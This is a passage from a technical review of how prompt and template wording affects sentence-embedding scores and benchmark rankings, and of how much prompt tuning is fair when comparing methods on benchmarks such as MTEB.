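All four STS gains are far smaller than the 23-point range across Zhang and colleagues' three templates on the same model, though two of those templates don't ask for one word. The gains are also smaller than the 8.6-point range across Lin and colleagues' six one-word prompts. With a trained probe, the gains from Pretended CoT and Knowledge Enhancement disappear, and the other two shrink to less than a point.

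PromptEOL is not an unusually weak baseline. As a control, Lei and colleagues averaged its features with those from seven paraphrases of its template, and the score fell from 70.03 to 62.72. Averaging features of similar quality would be unlikely to lower the score that much, so the paraphrases were probably much worse than the original. The control also shows that MetaEOL's gain doesn't come simply from using eight prompts.

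#### Which gains survive a change of wording

The best evidence is for MetaEOL. Lei and colleagues changed the instruction they had given GPT-4 and got completely different sets of task prompts. The average score was 76.17, with a standard deviation of 1.06, so a typical new set would still beat PromptEOL by about 6 points. They also replaced a tenth of the words in the sentiment prompts with synonyms, many of them unnatural. The score for those prompts alone had a standard deviation of only 0.67.

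Both tests used LLaMA 2 7B. The original eight prompts also raised scores by 2.77 points on Mistral 7B, 5.45 on LLaMA 3 8B and 6.73 on LLaMA 2 13B. However, the two sentiment prompts alone scored 67.06, below PromptEOL, while the two for paraphrases scored 73.03. Most of the gain therefore depends on including suitable tasks, and the exact wording seems to matter less.

MetaEOL's lead over echo embeddings is less certain. Lei and colleagues report a score of 66.05 for echo embeddings on LLaMA 2 7B, almost 10 points below MetaEOL. That score matches the one for the prompt that Springer and colleagues chose on the retrieval dataset. When they chose the prompt on an STS dataset instead, the echo average over nine other STS datasets rose from 66.18 to 69.37. About a third of the gap could therefore come from choosing the prompt for retrieval rather than STS.

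Zhang and colleagues tested Pretended CoT and Knowledge Enhancement in one wording each. They varied the model instead, and the results differ between the two prefixes:

| Model | PromptEOL | Gain from Pretended CoT | Gain from Knowledge Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 65.03 | +1.13 | −0.85 |
| OPT 1.3B | 73.18 | +1.23 | −1.46 |
| OPT 2.7B | 69.30 | +3.47 | −5.47 |
| OPT 6.7B | 72.10 | +2.81 | +2.50 |
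| OPT 13B | 71.86 | +3.58 | +3.72 |
| LLaMA 7B | 68.76 | +7.26 | +6.31 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 70.03 | +6.83 | +7.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.32 | +1.79 | +0.57 |

Pretended CoT improved results on every model, while Knowledge Enhancement worsened them on the three smallest. Part of these gains came from reading an earlier layer, which accounted for much of Pretended CoT's gain on LLaMA 2. A different sentence about thinking step by step could easily raise or lower results by as much as Pretended CoT improved them, and the experiments don't rule this out.

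Token Prepending improved the STS average with all four prompting methods on LLaMA 2 7B, but by very different amounts: 7.16 points for PromptEOL, 1.95 for MetaEOL, 0.68 for Pretended CoT and 0.40 for Knowledge Enhancement. The layer also changed for every method except Knowledge Enhancement, which gained the least. For PromptEOL, the 7.16 points compare the last layer without Token Prepending to layer 27 of 32 with it.

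For MetaEOL, the choice of layer may account for most of the improvement. Lei and colleagues raised its score by 1.65 points just by reading the third-to-last layer of a 4-bit version of the model, close to the 1.95 points that Token Prepending added. The method seems to have some effect of its own, since *Token Prepending* reports improvements for Pretended CoT and Knowledge Enhancement at every layer it examined. Still, the headline gain reflects PromptEOL's last layer more than the new technique.

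The four methods scored between 77.19 and 77.91 with Token Prepending, compared with 70.03 to 77.14 without it. *Token Prepending* concludes that the technique makes a model more robust to prompts. Much of the narrowing may have come simply from reading better layers, especially as the layers were tuned on STS-B development data. With Pretended CoT as the only prompt, the technique's gains on five models ranged from 0.50 points on Gemma 2 9B to 2.17 on Qwen2 7B.

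### Instructions for trained embedding models

Developers usually make an embedding model by training a pretrained language model on pairs of related texts. Many embedding models accept a prompt before the text, such as the instruction *Retrieve semantically similar text.* The MTEB benchmark uses one default prompt for each task, taken from either the task or the model's developer.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) compared these defaults with other reasonable instructions. The study tested six models on eleven tasks: three each for retrieval, classification and STS, and two for clustering. Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per task. Removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 prompts per task, averaging about eight words each.

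The coefficient of variation was moderate on a typical task, with medians of 2 to 6% depending on the model. But it reached 30 to 45% on some tasks for the three BGE models, a family of English embedding models in different sizes. The best and worst scores on Touché, a search for arguments on controversial questions, and STS15, a commonly used similarity dataset, show how different the extremes can be.

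| Model | Touché: worst | Touché: best | STS15: worst | STS15: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM mini | 0.218 | 0.644 | 0.821 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.383 | 0.699 | 0.784 | 0.914 |
| Multilingual E5 large | 0.342 | 0.545 | 0.855 | 0.910 |
| BGE large | 0.014 | 0.471 | 0.693 | 0.880 |
| BGE base | 0.035 | 0.497 | 0.700 | 0.880 |
| BGE small | 0.009 | 0.576 | 0.674 | 0.873 |

The BGE models find almost nothing on Touché when given the wrong instruction. The worst prompt for BGE small was *Retrieve relevant argument in eng for Touché Task 1: Argument Retrieval for Controversial Questions:*. Each of the six models did worst with a prompt containing "Touché Task 1", which few users would write. One of the two authors checked 100 generated prompts and accepted them all, including some that name the dataset. A stricter standard for reasonable prompts would remove some of the variation.

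Ordinary prompts can also change scores substantially. The instruction *Encode this text for retrieval:* brought Multilingual E5 down to 0.131 on FEVER, a task of finding evidence for claims, while Qwen3 still scored 0.853 on FEVER with its worst prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also wrote ten prompts per task by hand for the BGE models, and in most cases the scores were distributed much like those for the generated prompts.

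#### Was BGE trained to follow instructions?

The BGE results may be weak evidence about models that follow instructions, because BGE may not follow instructions in the same sense. *One Word Is Not Enough* describes BGE as using prefixes on search queries. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen list the same default prompt for BGE on all eleven tasks, and it is also a search phrase (*Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:*). If BGE learned only this phrase, an instruction to classify a tweet is just extra text in front of the tweet.

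A single search phrase would also explain why some of BGE's default scores are so low. On tweet sentiment, the default gave BGE base 0.417, its worst result, while *Label this example:* gave 0.518. On STS22, which compares news articles, the default gave 0.466 and the best prompt gave 0.678. However, the default beat every generated prompt on STS14 and STS15, so a search phrase isn't always a bad choice for similarity tasks. The BGE models are unstable, but their instability partly reflects how they handle prompts they may never have been trained on.

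#### Why default prompts often do well

For most of the six models, the reported scores tend to be higher than the median score from the generated prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to p-hacking, where researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives the best result. A developer can unintentionally inflate a score in the same way by keeping the prompt that worked best during development.

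A more innocent explanation is that a model should do best with an instruction it saw during training. On STS14 and STS15, the default was the best prompt for all six models. For the three models outside the BGE family, that default was *Retrieve semantically similar text.* The training set-up that Springer and colleagues adopted from another E5 model contains that exact instruction. It also contains the exact default for MIRACL, a Wikipedia-based retrieval task on which Qwen3's reported score is well above the main cluster of its scores.

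A high default score therefore isn't evidence that a developer searched for a lucky prompt. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know which instructions each model was trained on and how many prompts its developer tried. Either way, the default score isn't representative of ordinary use, because many users will write their own instructions.

### How far a rank can move

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen rank the models by Borda count, which uses only the order of the scores on each task. For model m and T tasks, it is

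B_m = (1/T) Σ_t (number of other models that score below m on task t)

With six models, B ranges from 0 for a model that came last on every task to 5 for one that won every task, and the model with the highest B ranks first. A lead of a tenth of a point on a task counts as much as a lead of twenty points, so when models are close, a small change in task score can change their ranks.

They then changed the prompts in two ways. In the milder test, one model used its best prompt on each task and the other five kept their defaults. In the extreme test, one model used its best prompts and the others used their worst. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew the tasks and the prompts at random 1,000 times, with replacement, and ranked the models again each time. The average ranks were:

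| Model | All defaults | Its best, others' defaults | Its best, others' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM mini | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Multilingual E5 large | 3.01 | 3.01 | 1.01 |
| BGE large | 4.05 | 3.90 | 1.06 |
| BGE base | 5.35 | 4.38 | 1.14 |
| BGE small | 5.58 | 4.24 | 1.17 |

The paper's main example of the milder test is BGE large, which rises from fifth to third and overtakes Multilingual E5. The resampled ranks only weakly support this. BGE large starts at about fourth and barely moves, while Multilingual E5 stays ahead with an average rank of 3.12. BGE large then beats an average of 2.0 of the other five models per task, and Multilingual E5 beats 2.5.

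Resampling slightly understates what the best prompts can do, because a random draw of 40 prompts with replacement leaves out any particular prompt about 37% of the time. BGE large reached third place in some draws, but the clearest effect in the milder test is that the smallest BGE model can overtake both larger ones. The top three places did not change when prompts were optimised for one of the models holding them. Each model's best prompts were also chosen by their test scores, which may have inflated those scores and contributed to the changes lower in the ranking.

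In the extreme test, any of the six models can come first, including BGE small, which starts last. This is an upper bound on what favourable prompts can achieve, because someone who submits a model to a public leaderboard can't choose the prompts for its rivals. The test also gives every rival the worst of about 40 prompts on every task, and some of those prompts severely lower a model's scores, as the table of extremes shows.

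The extreme test is closer to what can happen in a research paper, where the same authors choose the prompts for their own method and for the baselines. They can skew the results unintentionally by spending more time on one method's prompts, or by taking a baseline's prompt from a paper about another task, as in the comparison between MetaEOL and echo embeddings.

None of the six models has more than 0.6 billion parameters, and all the tests were in English, so larger models and other languages may behave differently. But a larger model can still be sensitive to input format. In tests with single words, *One Word Is Not Enough* raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.286 to 0.567 by changing the format. The higher figure is for the best of eight formats, chosen using the test data.

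### Rewording the texts instead

A benchmark can also hold the instruction fixed and reword the texts. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, used the language model Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase MTEB's texts at the time of testing. They generated six versions with different random seeds and kept the original human ratings. Their concern is that developers may have tuned their models to MTEB's fixed sentences. The averages over nine English STS datasets were:

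| Model | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.90 | 79.87 | −5.03 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.43 | 79.34 | −5.09 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 81.45 | 78.75 | −2.70 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.35 | 75.39 | −4.96 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 69.31 | 67.62 | −1.69 |

Every model loses points when the texts are paraphrased, but their overall order stays the same, even when six other kinds of English task are included. The gaps are less stable. For example, mxbai's lead over e5-mistral shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6. The order also often changes on single datasets. A different model comes first on five of the nine STS datasets, although some of the new leads are tiny, such as 0.16 points on STS13.

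The lower scores may partly reflect changes in meaning rather than fragile features. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence, the old human rating no longer fits the pair, and even perfect features would lose points. Gemma rated the similarity between its paraphrases and the originals at 4.26 out of 5 on average, and three other language models gave averages of 4.22 to 4.68, so small shifts in meaning were common enough to explain some of the loss. Frank and Afli also found early signs that models which paraphrase more freely cause larger drops.

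Rewording an instruction doesn't have this problem, because the texts and their correct ratings stay the same. Both studies tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Paraphrasing the texts lowered its STS average by 4.2 points, from 81.42 to 77.19. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's test, replacing the default instruction with the worst of 44 others lowered its STS15 score by 13 points. The 13-point loss is for the most harmful prompt, while the 4.2-point loss is an average over six sets of paraphrases, so we can't conclude that this model is generally more sensitive to instructions than to the wording of the texts.

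## How much prompt tuning is fair in a comparison

If changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of two methods, anyone comparing them has to decide how much prompt tuning to allow. The result depends on somebody's first guess at a prompt if there is no search, and it may depend on who searched harder if search is unlimited.

### Reasons to allow search

Using the same prompt for every method usually favors the method or model the prompt's author had in mind. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested 30 templates on each of 19 models and compared the lists of the ten best templates for every pair of models. They measured overlap by dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would give about 0.2. The measured overlap rose above 0.5 for only a few pairs and was often low even for models from the same family.

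The choice of a fixed format can also affect which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models. When one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

Leaving out prompts can make a comparison unfair. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua et al., 2025) reports that the BGE embedding models scored well below their published results until the benchmark's software supported their prefixes.

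But search is also biased, because it can only choose from its candidate prompts. None of the 500 templates that T5 generated for BERT came within 8 points of the best handwritten one, so a method with unsuitable candidates can lose even after a long search. Averaging over many varied prompts also avoids relying on a single one, and it needs no labels to choose among them.

Another argument is that the prompt is part of the method, like the learning rate (the step size in training). It would be unfair to compare two training methods using a learning rate that suits only one of them. MTEB treats prompts similarly. It gives models information such as the task type and lets developers decide how to use it, which Chung and colleagues say makes evaluation more realistic.

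If the prompt is part of the method, though, so is the search that found it, because other people can't apply the method to a new task unless they know how to find a prompt for it. The comparison with learning rates is also limited, because a template can contain an answer and a learning rate can't. An AutoPrompt template, for example, made BERT answer *bishop* for every subject.

Finally, users tune their prompts too, so an untuned score may underestimate the performance they will get. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that trying even a few prompts can raise a developer's score by up to 10 percentage points with almost no effort.

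Tuning a prompt takes little effort only for someone who already has labelled examples to score the prompts with. With five examples, the selection methods Perez and colleagues tested were only slightly better than choosing a prompt at random. Tuning can also take a lot of computation in document search, because some embedding models use a prompt for the documents as well as the queries, and trying another document prompt means encoding the whole collection again.

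### Reasons to restrict it

Prompt search brings labels into methods that papers describe as unsupervised or training-free. Perez and colleagues argue that a method that uses a large labelled set to choose its prompt should be compared with supervised methods that use the same total number of labelled examples. By this standard, the *PromptBERT* template, which was chosen using 1,500 rated sentence pairs, should be compared with methods trained on that many pairs. Its lead of 1.6 STS points over whitening also looks less impressive because whitening needs no ratings.

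One argument for searching over templates is that the choice takes very little information from the labels. Picking one of eight templates conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and picking one of 500 about 9 bits, which is far too little to store the ratings. (Learned template vectors have no such limit.) But the eight handwritten BERT templates differed by up to 34 points, so those three bits could raise a score more than most new methods do. A method that chooses its template this way is still training-free, though it does use labels.

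Search budgets are also often unequal and unreported. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the ranges searched. The survey is old and mostly concerns training settings, but the same problem applies to prompts, including the handwritten ones in *PromptBERT*.

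Papers should report their search budgets, but some comparisons that omit them are still useful. Dodge and colleagues note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more search would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

A stronger objection is that users should expect a lower score than the best prompt's. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested language models on one benchmark with an average of 240 paraphrased instructions per task. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B both reached 0.74 with their best instructions, the highest score of any model, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all the instructions. With 100 examples per instruction, luck probably raised the best scores by several hundredths, but it can't explain gaps of more than 0.5.

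Copying the winning prompt works for users who have the same model and a similar task. The low overlap between different models' lists of good templates suggests that it will often fail with another model.

The data used for choosing prompts may also resemble the test data too closely. Five of the seven usual STS test sets come from competitions that also supplied sentence pairs for STS-B, the set that *PromptBERT* used to choose its template. Some development pairs may even appear in the test sets. SICK-R comes from elsewhere, so it is a better check. The handwritten template still clearly helped on SICK-R, which suggests its benefit is general. But replacing the template's words with learned vectors added much less there than it did on average.

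### Three questions, three statistics

Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the comparison is clear. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different purposes need different metrics. For frozen features, the main cases are:

| Question | Statistic | What the comparison must fix |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model contain? | Best score found, with controls | The controls |
| Which method should a user deploy? | Expected score of the best prompt after k trials | The user's own k and labelled data |
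| How robust is the method? | Mean and worst case over many prompts | The set of prompts |

When the goal is to find out what information a model contains, a longer prompt search is better, provided that a control, such as running the same search on an untrained network, measures how much the search can learn from its labels. If the best prompt found still scores low, that is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a longer search might find it.

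If a comparison is meant to guide deployment, k should be the number of prompts that a user will realistically try. A score that took 500 trials to reach is of little use to somebody who will write three prompts. If the comparison is meant to test robustness, it should involve no prompt search, since the aim is to find out how well the features perform with whatever wording occurs to people.

An invented example shows how these questions can have different answers. Suppose that method A's STS score averages 66 over prompts, with a standard deviation of 4. Method B averages 68, with a standard deviation of 1. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. If m is the mean and σ the standard deviation, the expected best score among k random prompts is

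m + c_k σ

where c_k is the same constant as in the formula for selection inflation. In that formula, the prompts were equally good and the winner's lead was luck. Here the prompts really differ, so the gain is real.

A user can't observe the true scores, however, and has to choose on a limited set of labelled pairs. Let e be the standard deviation of the measurement error that prompts don't share. The chosen prompt's expected true score is then

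m + c_k σ² / √(σ² + e²)

With 32 rated pairs, the standard error is about 9 points. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.75, e is half that, or about 4.5 points.

| Prompts tried | A, true scores known | B, true scores known | A, chosen on 32 pairs | B, chosen on 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
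| 5 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| 10 | 72.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 68.3 |

With accurate scores, B leads with one or two prompts and A leads with three or more. Choosing the prompt on 32 pairs makes the methods practically equal at three prompts and cuts A's lead at ten prompts from 2.6 points to 1.8. If the prompts shared none of their error, A would need seven prompts to catch up.

Someone who cares about robustness should prefer B, no matter how many prompts other people try. The worst of ten prompts would score 59.8 on average with A and 66.5 with B.

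Unequal prompt budgets can reverse the result of a comparison. A leads by 4.2 points if it gets ten prompts and B gets one, but B leads by 3.5 if the budgets are swapped. With one random prompt each, A would win 31% of the time.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, for platforms that need both a high best score and consistency. With scores between 0 and 1, it is

best × (1 − (best − mean))

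After ten prompts, the combined score is 0.677 for A and 0.685 for B. A leads by 2.6 points on best score, while B leads by 2 points on the mean and by less than one on the combined score. The combined score is a reasonable compromise when the purpose is mixed, but its formula fixes the relative weight of best score and consistency, and a particular user may weigh them quite differently.

Real prompt scores are often far from normally distributed. Lin and colleagues ran six one-word prompts on Mistral, and the scores spanned 15.8 points, but only 2.1 without the worst prompt. That one prompt makes the standard deviation large, so a search could gain much less than the formula predicts. Calculating expected-best curves from actual scores is therefore better.

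### Expected-best curves and equal budgets

Dodge and colleagues provide a way to do this without extra experiments. Suppose that a researcher has scored K templates, which in ascending order are s_1 to s_K. Their estimate of the expected best of k is

Σ_j s_j [ (j/K)^k − ((j − 1)/K)^k ]

The term in brackets is the probability that the best of k random draws is s_j. Researchers can plot the result for every k up to K, so that readers can look up the result for their own budget.

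Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It allows the same score to come up more than once among the k draws, which wastes some of them. Their alternative averages the best score over all sets of k different trials:

Σ_j s_j C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the five BERT templates that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius scored (63.4, 63.4, 69.3, 69.6 and 70.4), the expected best of two is 68.8 by the original formula and 69.2 by the corrected one.

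The difference can matter when methods are close. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials, the original formula put the wrong neural network ahead for budgets of 20 or more. They also found that, with 50 trials, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the expected best contained the true value only about 70% of the time at k = 20. Both formulas assume random draws, so they don't describe a person who improves each template after seeing the last one's score.

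Conclusions about frozen features can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues compared fixed GloVe word vectors, GloVe combined with frozen ELMo features, and fine-tuned ELMo for classifying film reviews. GloVe was best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo at ten days. An earlier study's recommendation to use frozen features rather than fine-tuning was therefore right only for some budgets.

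Equal budgets are a sensible default but don't guarantee a fair comparison. In another of their experiments, logistic regression did better than a convolutional network with budgets of up to ten trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. Training took about 1.6 seconds for the regression and 39 seconds for the network, though on different hardware, so the same number of trials took much longer for the network. Prompt methods raise the same problem, since one trial of MetaEOL uses eight prompts and echo embeddings process each text twice.

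Prompt tuning done in earlier work also counts. Jiang and colleagues built PromptEOL from the template they had found for BERT, so a researcher who uses PromptEOL as a baseline benefits from their search without doing any tuning. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, so they concentrate on reporting.

### Rules for reporting several prompts

The least controversial rule is to choose prompts on separate data, so that the selection doesn't inflate the reported score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this for anyone who reports a best score. Voronov and colleagues add that researchers should describe how they selected prompts and use the same procedure in every setting, including the baselines.

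The separate data used to choose a prompt still have to suit the prompt's intended task. Data from a different task are less likely to overlap with the test data but may lead to an unsuitable prompt. When Springer and colleagues chose echo prompts on a retrieval dataset instead of a similarity dataset, the STS average was about 3 points lower.

Testing several prompts per task gives readers a mean as well as a best score. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the prompts don't all need manual checking. Between 10 and 16% of their automatic paraphrases were faulty, but removing them hardly changed the ranking of models by best, average or combined score. The worst score is probably more sensitive to faulty prompts, since a single odd phrase can determine it, as "Touché Task 1" did in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's tests.

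Ranges also need care. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the interval from the worst format to the best, and their tool FormatSpread estimates it with a limited number of model runs. It works in five steps:

1. A grammar generates formats with the same meaning but different separators, spacing, capitals and numbering.
2. For each format, the tool keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far.
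3. It draws a random value from each distribution and tests the format with the highest value on another batch of examples. Formats that seem good, or that it has barely tested, therefore get more runs.
4. It updates that format's distribution and repeats the process until it has used half the budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

With ten formats per task, the median range was 7.5 accuracy points. For GPT-3.5, the tool searched 320 formats on each of 53 tasks, at an average cost of less than $10 per task. The median range was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

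A range of accuracies across prompt formats is hard to interpret without the number of formats and examples, because measurement error widens the range. For example, if ten formats all had a true accuracy of 70%, their highest and lowest scores on 1,000 examples would differ by about 4.5 points if their errors were independent, or by about half that if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. Part of a 7.5-point range could therefore be noise.

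FormatSpread isn't directly suited to STS scores, because they are rank correlations, not counts of right and wrong answers. It is also less necessary for STS, because running 40 templates on all 1,500 development pairs takes 120,000 model runs, far fewer than the 900,000 that Jiang and colleagues used to choose a demonstration for each OPT model.

### Removing the choice of prompt

Template ensembles avoid choosing a single prompt by combining several. Voronov and colleagues ran each text through five random templates, averaged the label probabilities and took the most probable label. They tried this with three ways of getting an answer from the model. The direct method takes the most probable label, the channel method takes the label that makes the text most probable, and calibration corrects for the model's general preference for some labels. These are the accuracies of LLaMA 2 70B on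 film reviews, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | One template | Five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.83 (0.14) | 0.95 (0.01) |
| Channel | 0.83 (0.08) | 0.92 (0.01) |
| Calibration | 0.88 (0.13) | 0.94 (0.03) |

Ensembling improves every method and makes the results much more stable, but it also changes how the methods compare. With one template, the direct method ties with the channel method and trails calibration by 5 points. With five templates, it leads the channel method by 3 points and is about level with calibration. A benchmark that adopted ensembles would therefore favour the methods that gain most from averaging, and every test would need five times as much compute.

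Averaging feature vectors across prompts doesn't always help. Lei and colleagues found that averaging PromptEOL's features with those from seven paraphrases of its prompt made them worse, so a user with one good template would do better to use it alone.

Developers can instead build a few fixed prompts into training. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen suggest this as an alternative to training for robustness, and give the Jina v5 embedding models as an example. Some E5 models similarly expect only the prefixes *query:* and *passage:*. Users then have no wording to choose, so the leaderboard tests the prompts they will use. However, they can't describe an unusual task to the model, and this approach doesn't help with a frozen language model whose training included no such prompts.

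Training on many different templates only partly fixes prompt sensitivity. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. Using several templates raised the worst template's score for the smallest Llama model from 0.210 to as much as 0.363, but the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57% of performance. Two training methods more complicated than varying the templates did not reliably do better.

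Those figures are for written answers. Contrastive fine-tuning reduced the differences between Zhang and colleagues' three templates to at most 0.33 STS points, but they tested each model with the template it was trained on.

### Does the scoring method cause the sensitivity?

These rules would matter less if prompt sensitivity came mostly from poor scoring, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the usual scoring, which takes the answer option with the highest probability, with scoring by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the written answer and decided whether it matched the correct one.

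On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.005. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 0.17, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 0.023, so 0.017 is probably meant.)

Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman correlations between the rankings. For the same four open models, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three, where the template still affected the order considerably. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA includes three commercial models.

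For mathematics problems, careful rules for recognizing equivalent answers gave a correlation of 0.96, and the judge did no better. This supports the claim that bad scoring rules, rather than automatic rules in general, exaggerate prompt sensitivity.

Individual answers varied more across templates than the averages did, evidently because gains and losses on different questions cancel out. When people checked a sample of answers, all twelve templates led to the same verdict on 73% of questions, but on only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond.

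The results cast doubt on some of the evidence that answers are sensitive to the prompt. Sclar and colleagues scored answers mainly by the probability of the options, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on two of their three benchmarks. Some of the low averages and reversed rankings may therefore come from answers given in an unexpected form.

These findings don't carry over directly to frozen features, because a vector has no alternative phrasing for a judge to recognize, and the human ratings in an STS test stay the same whatever the template. But the scoring method still matters. Adding the same vector to every feature can change how cosine similarity ranks pairs without affecting a retrained probe, so part of the sensitivity under direct inference comes from cosine similarity rather than missing information.

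Calling that part an artifact would be misleading, though, because many people search and compare texts with cosine similarity, and they would get the worse results that the benchmark measures. A trained classifier doesn't always remove the sensitivity either. MTEB trains a classifier for tweet sentiment, and BGE base's score on that task still varied by at least 10 points.

### What MTEB requires

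MTEB's submission rules cover whether others can reproduce a score, but not how the developer found the prompt. Chung and colleagues describe three requirements for submitted results: a documented reference implementation of the model, public review, and a record of the versions of the software, datasets and model. These rules came from the maintainers' experience of replacing self-reported scores with verified ones, when differences in how models used prompts were among the main obstacles.

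The current instructions in MTEB's *Adding a Model* let contributors put their own prompts in the model's configuration. On the checklist, they confirm that the model loads and is publicly available, that they have tested it on representative tasks and, if there is a paper, that they have reproduced its results on at least one benchmark. The checklist has no items on how many prompts they tried, what data they used to choose among them or how much the score varies. The reference implementation includes the final prompt, so anyone can test other wordings.

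Version 2 of the software, announced in October 2025 (MTEB, 2025), inserts instructions into each model's own template. The announced changes also include saved predictions and more dataset statistics, but not scoring over several prompts. Enevoldsen, who co-wrote *Maintaining MTEB*, has since called for such scoring in the paper with Kostiuk.

MTEB already has a disclosure rule for a related problem. It encourages developers to list their training datasets and calculates a zero-shot score,

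z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is how many of them the model trained on. A model that never trained on a dataset but used it to choose among 40 prompts would still get full marks.

A rule about prompts could penalize honest reporting, as the leaderboard's first rule about this score did. At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a perfect zero-shot score or unknown training data, which hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data. After complaints, the maintainers stopped hiding these models and displayed the information instead. If the maintainers asked for prompt-search budgets and then penalized large ones, developers would have a similar reason not to report them.
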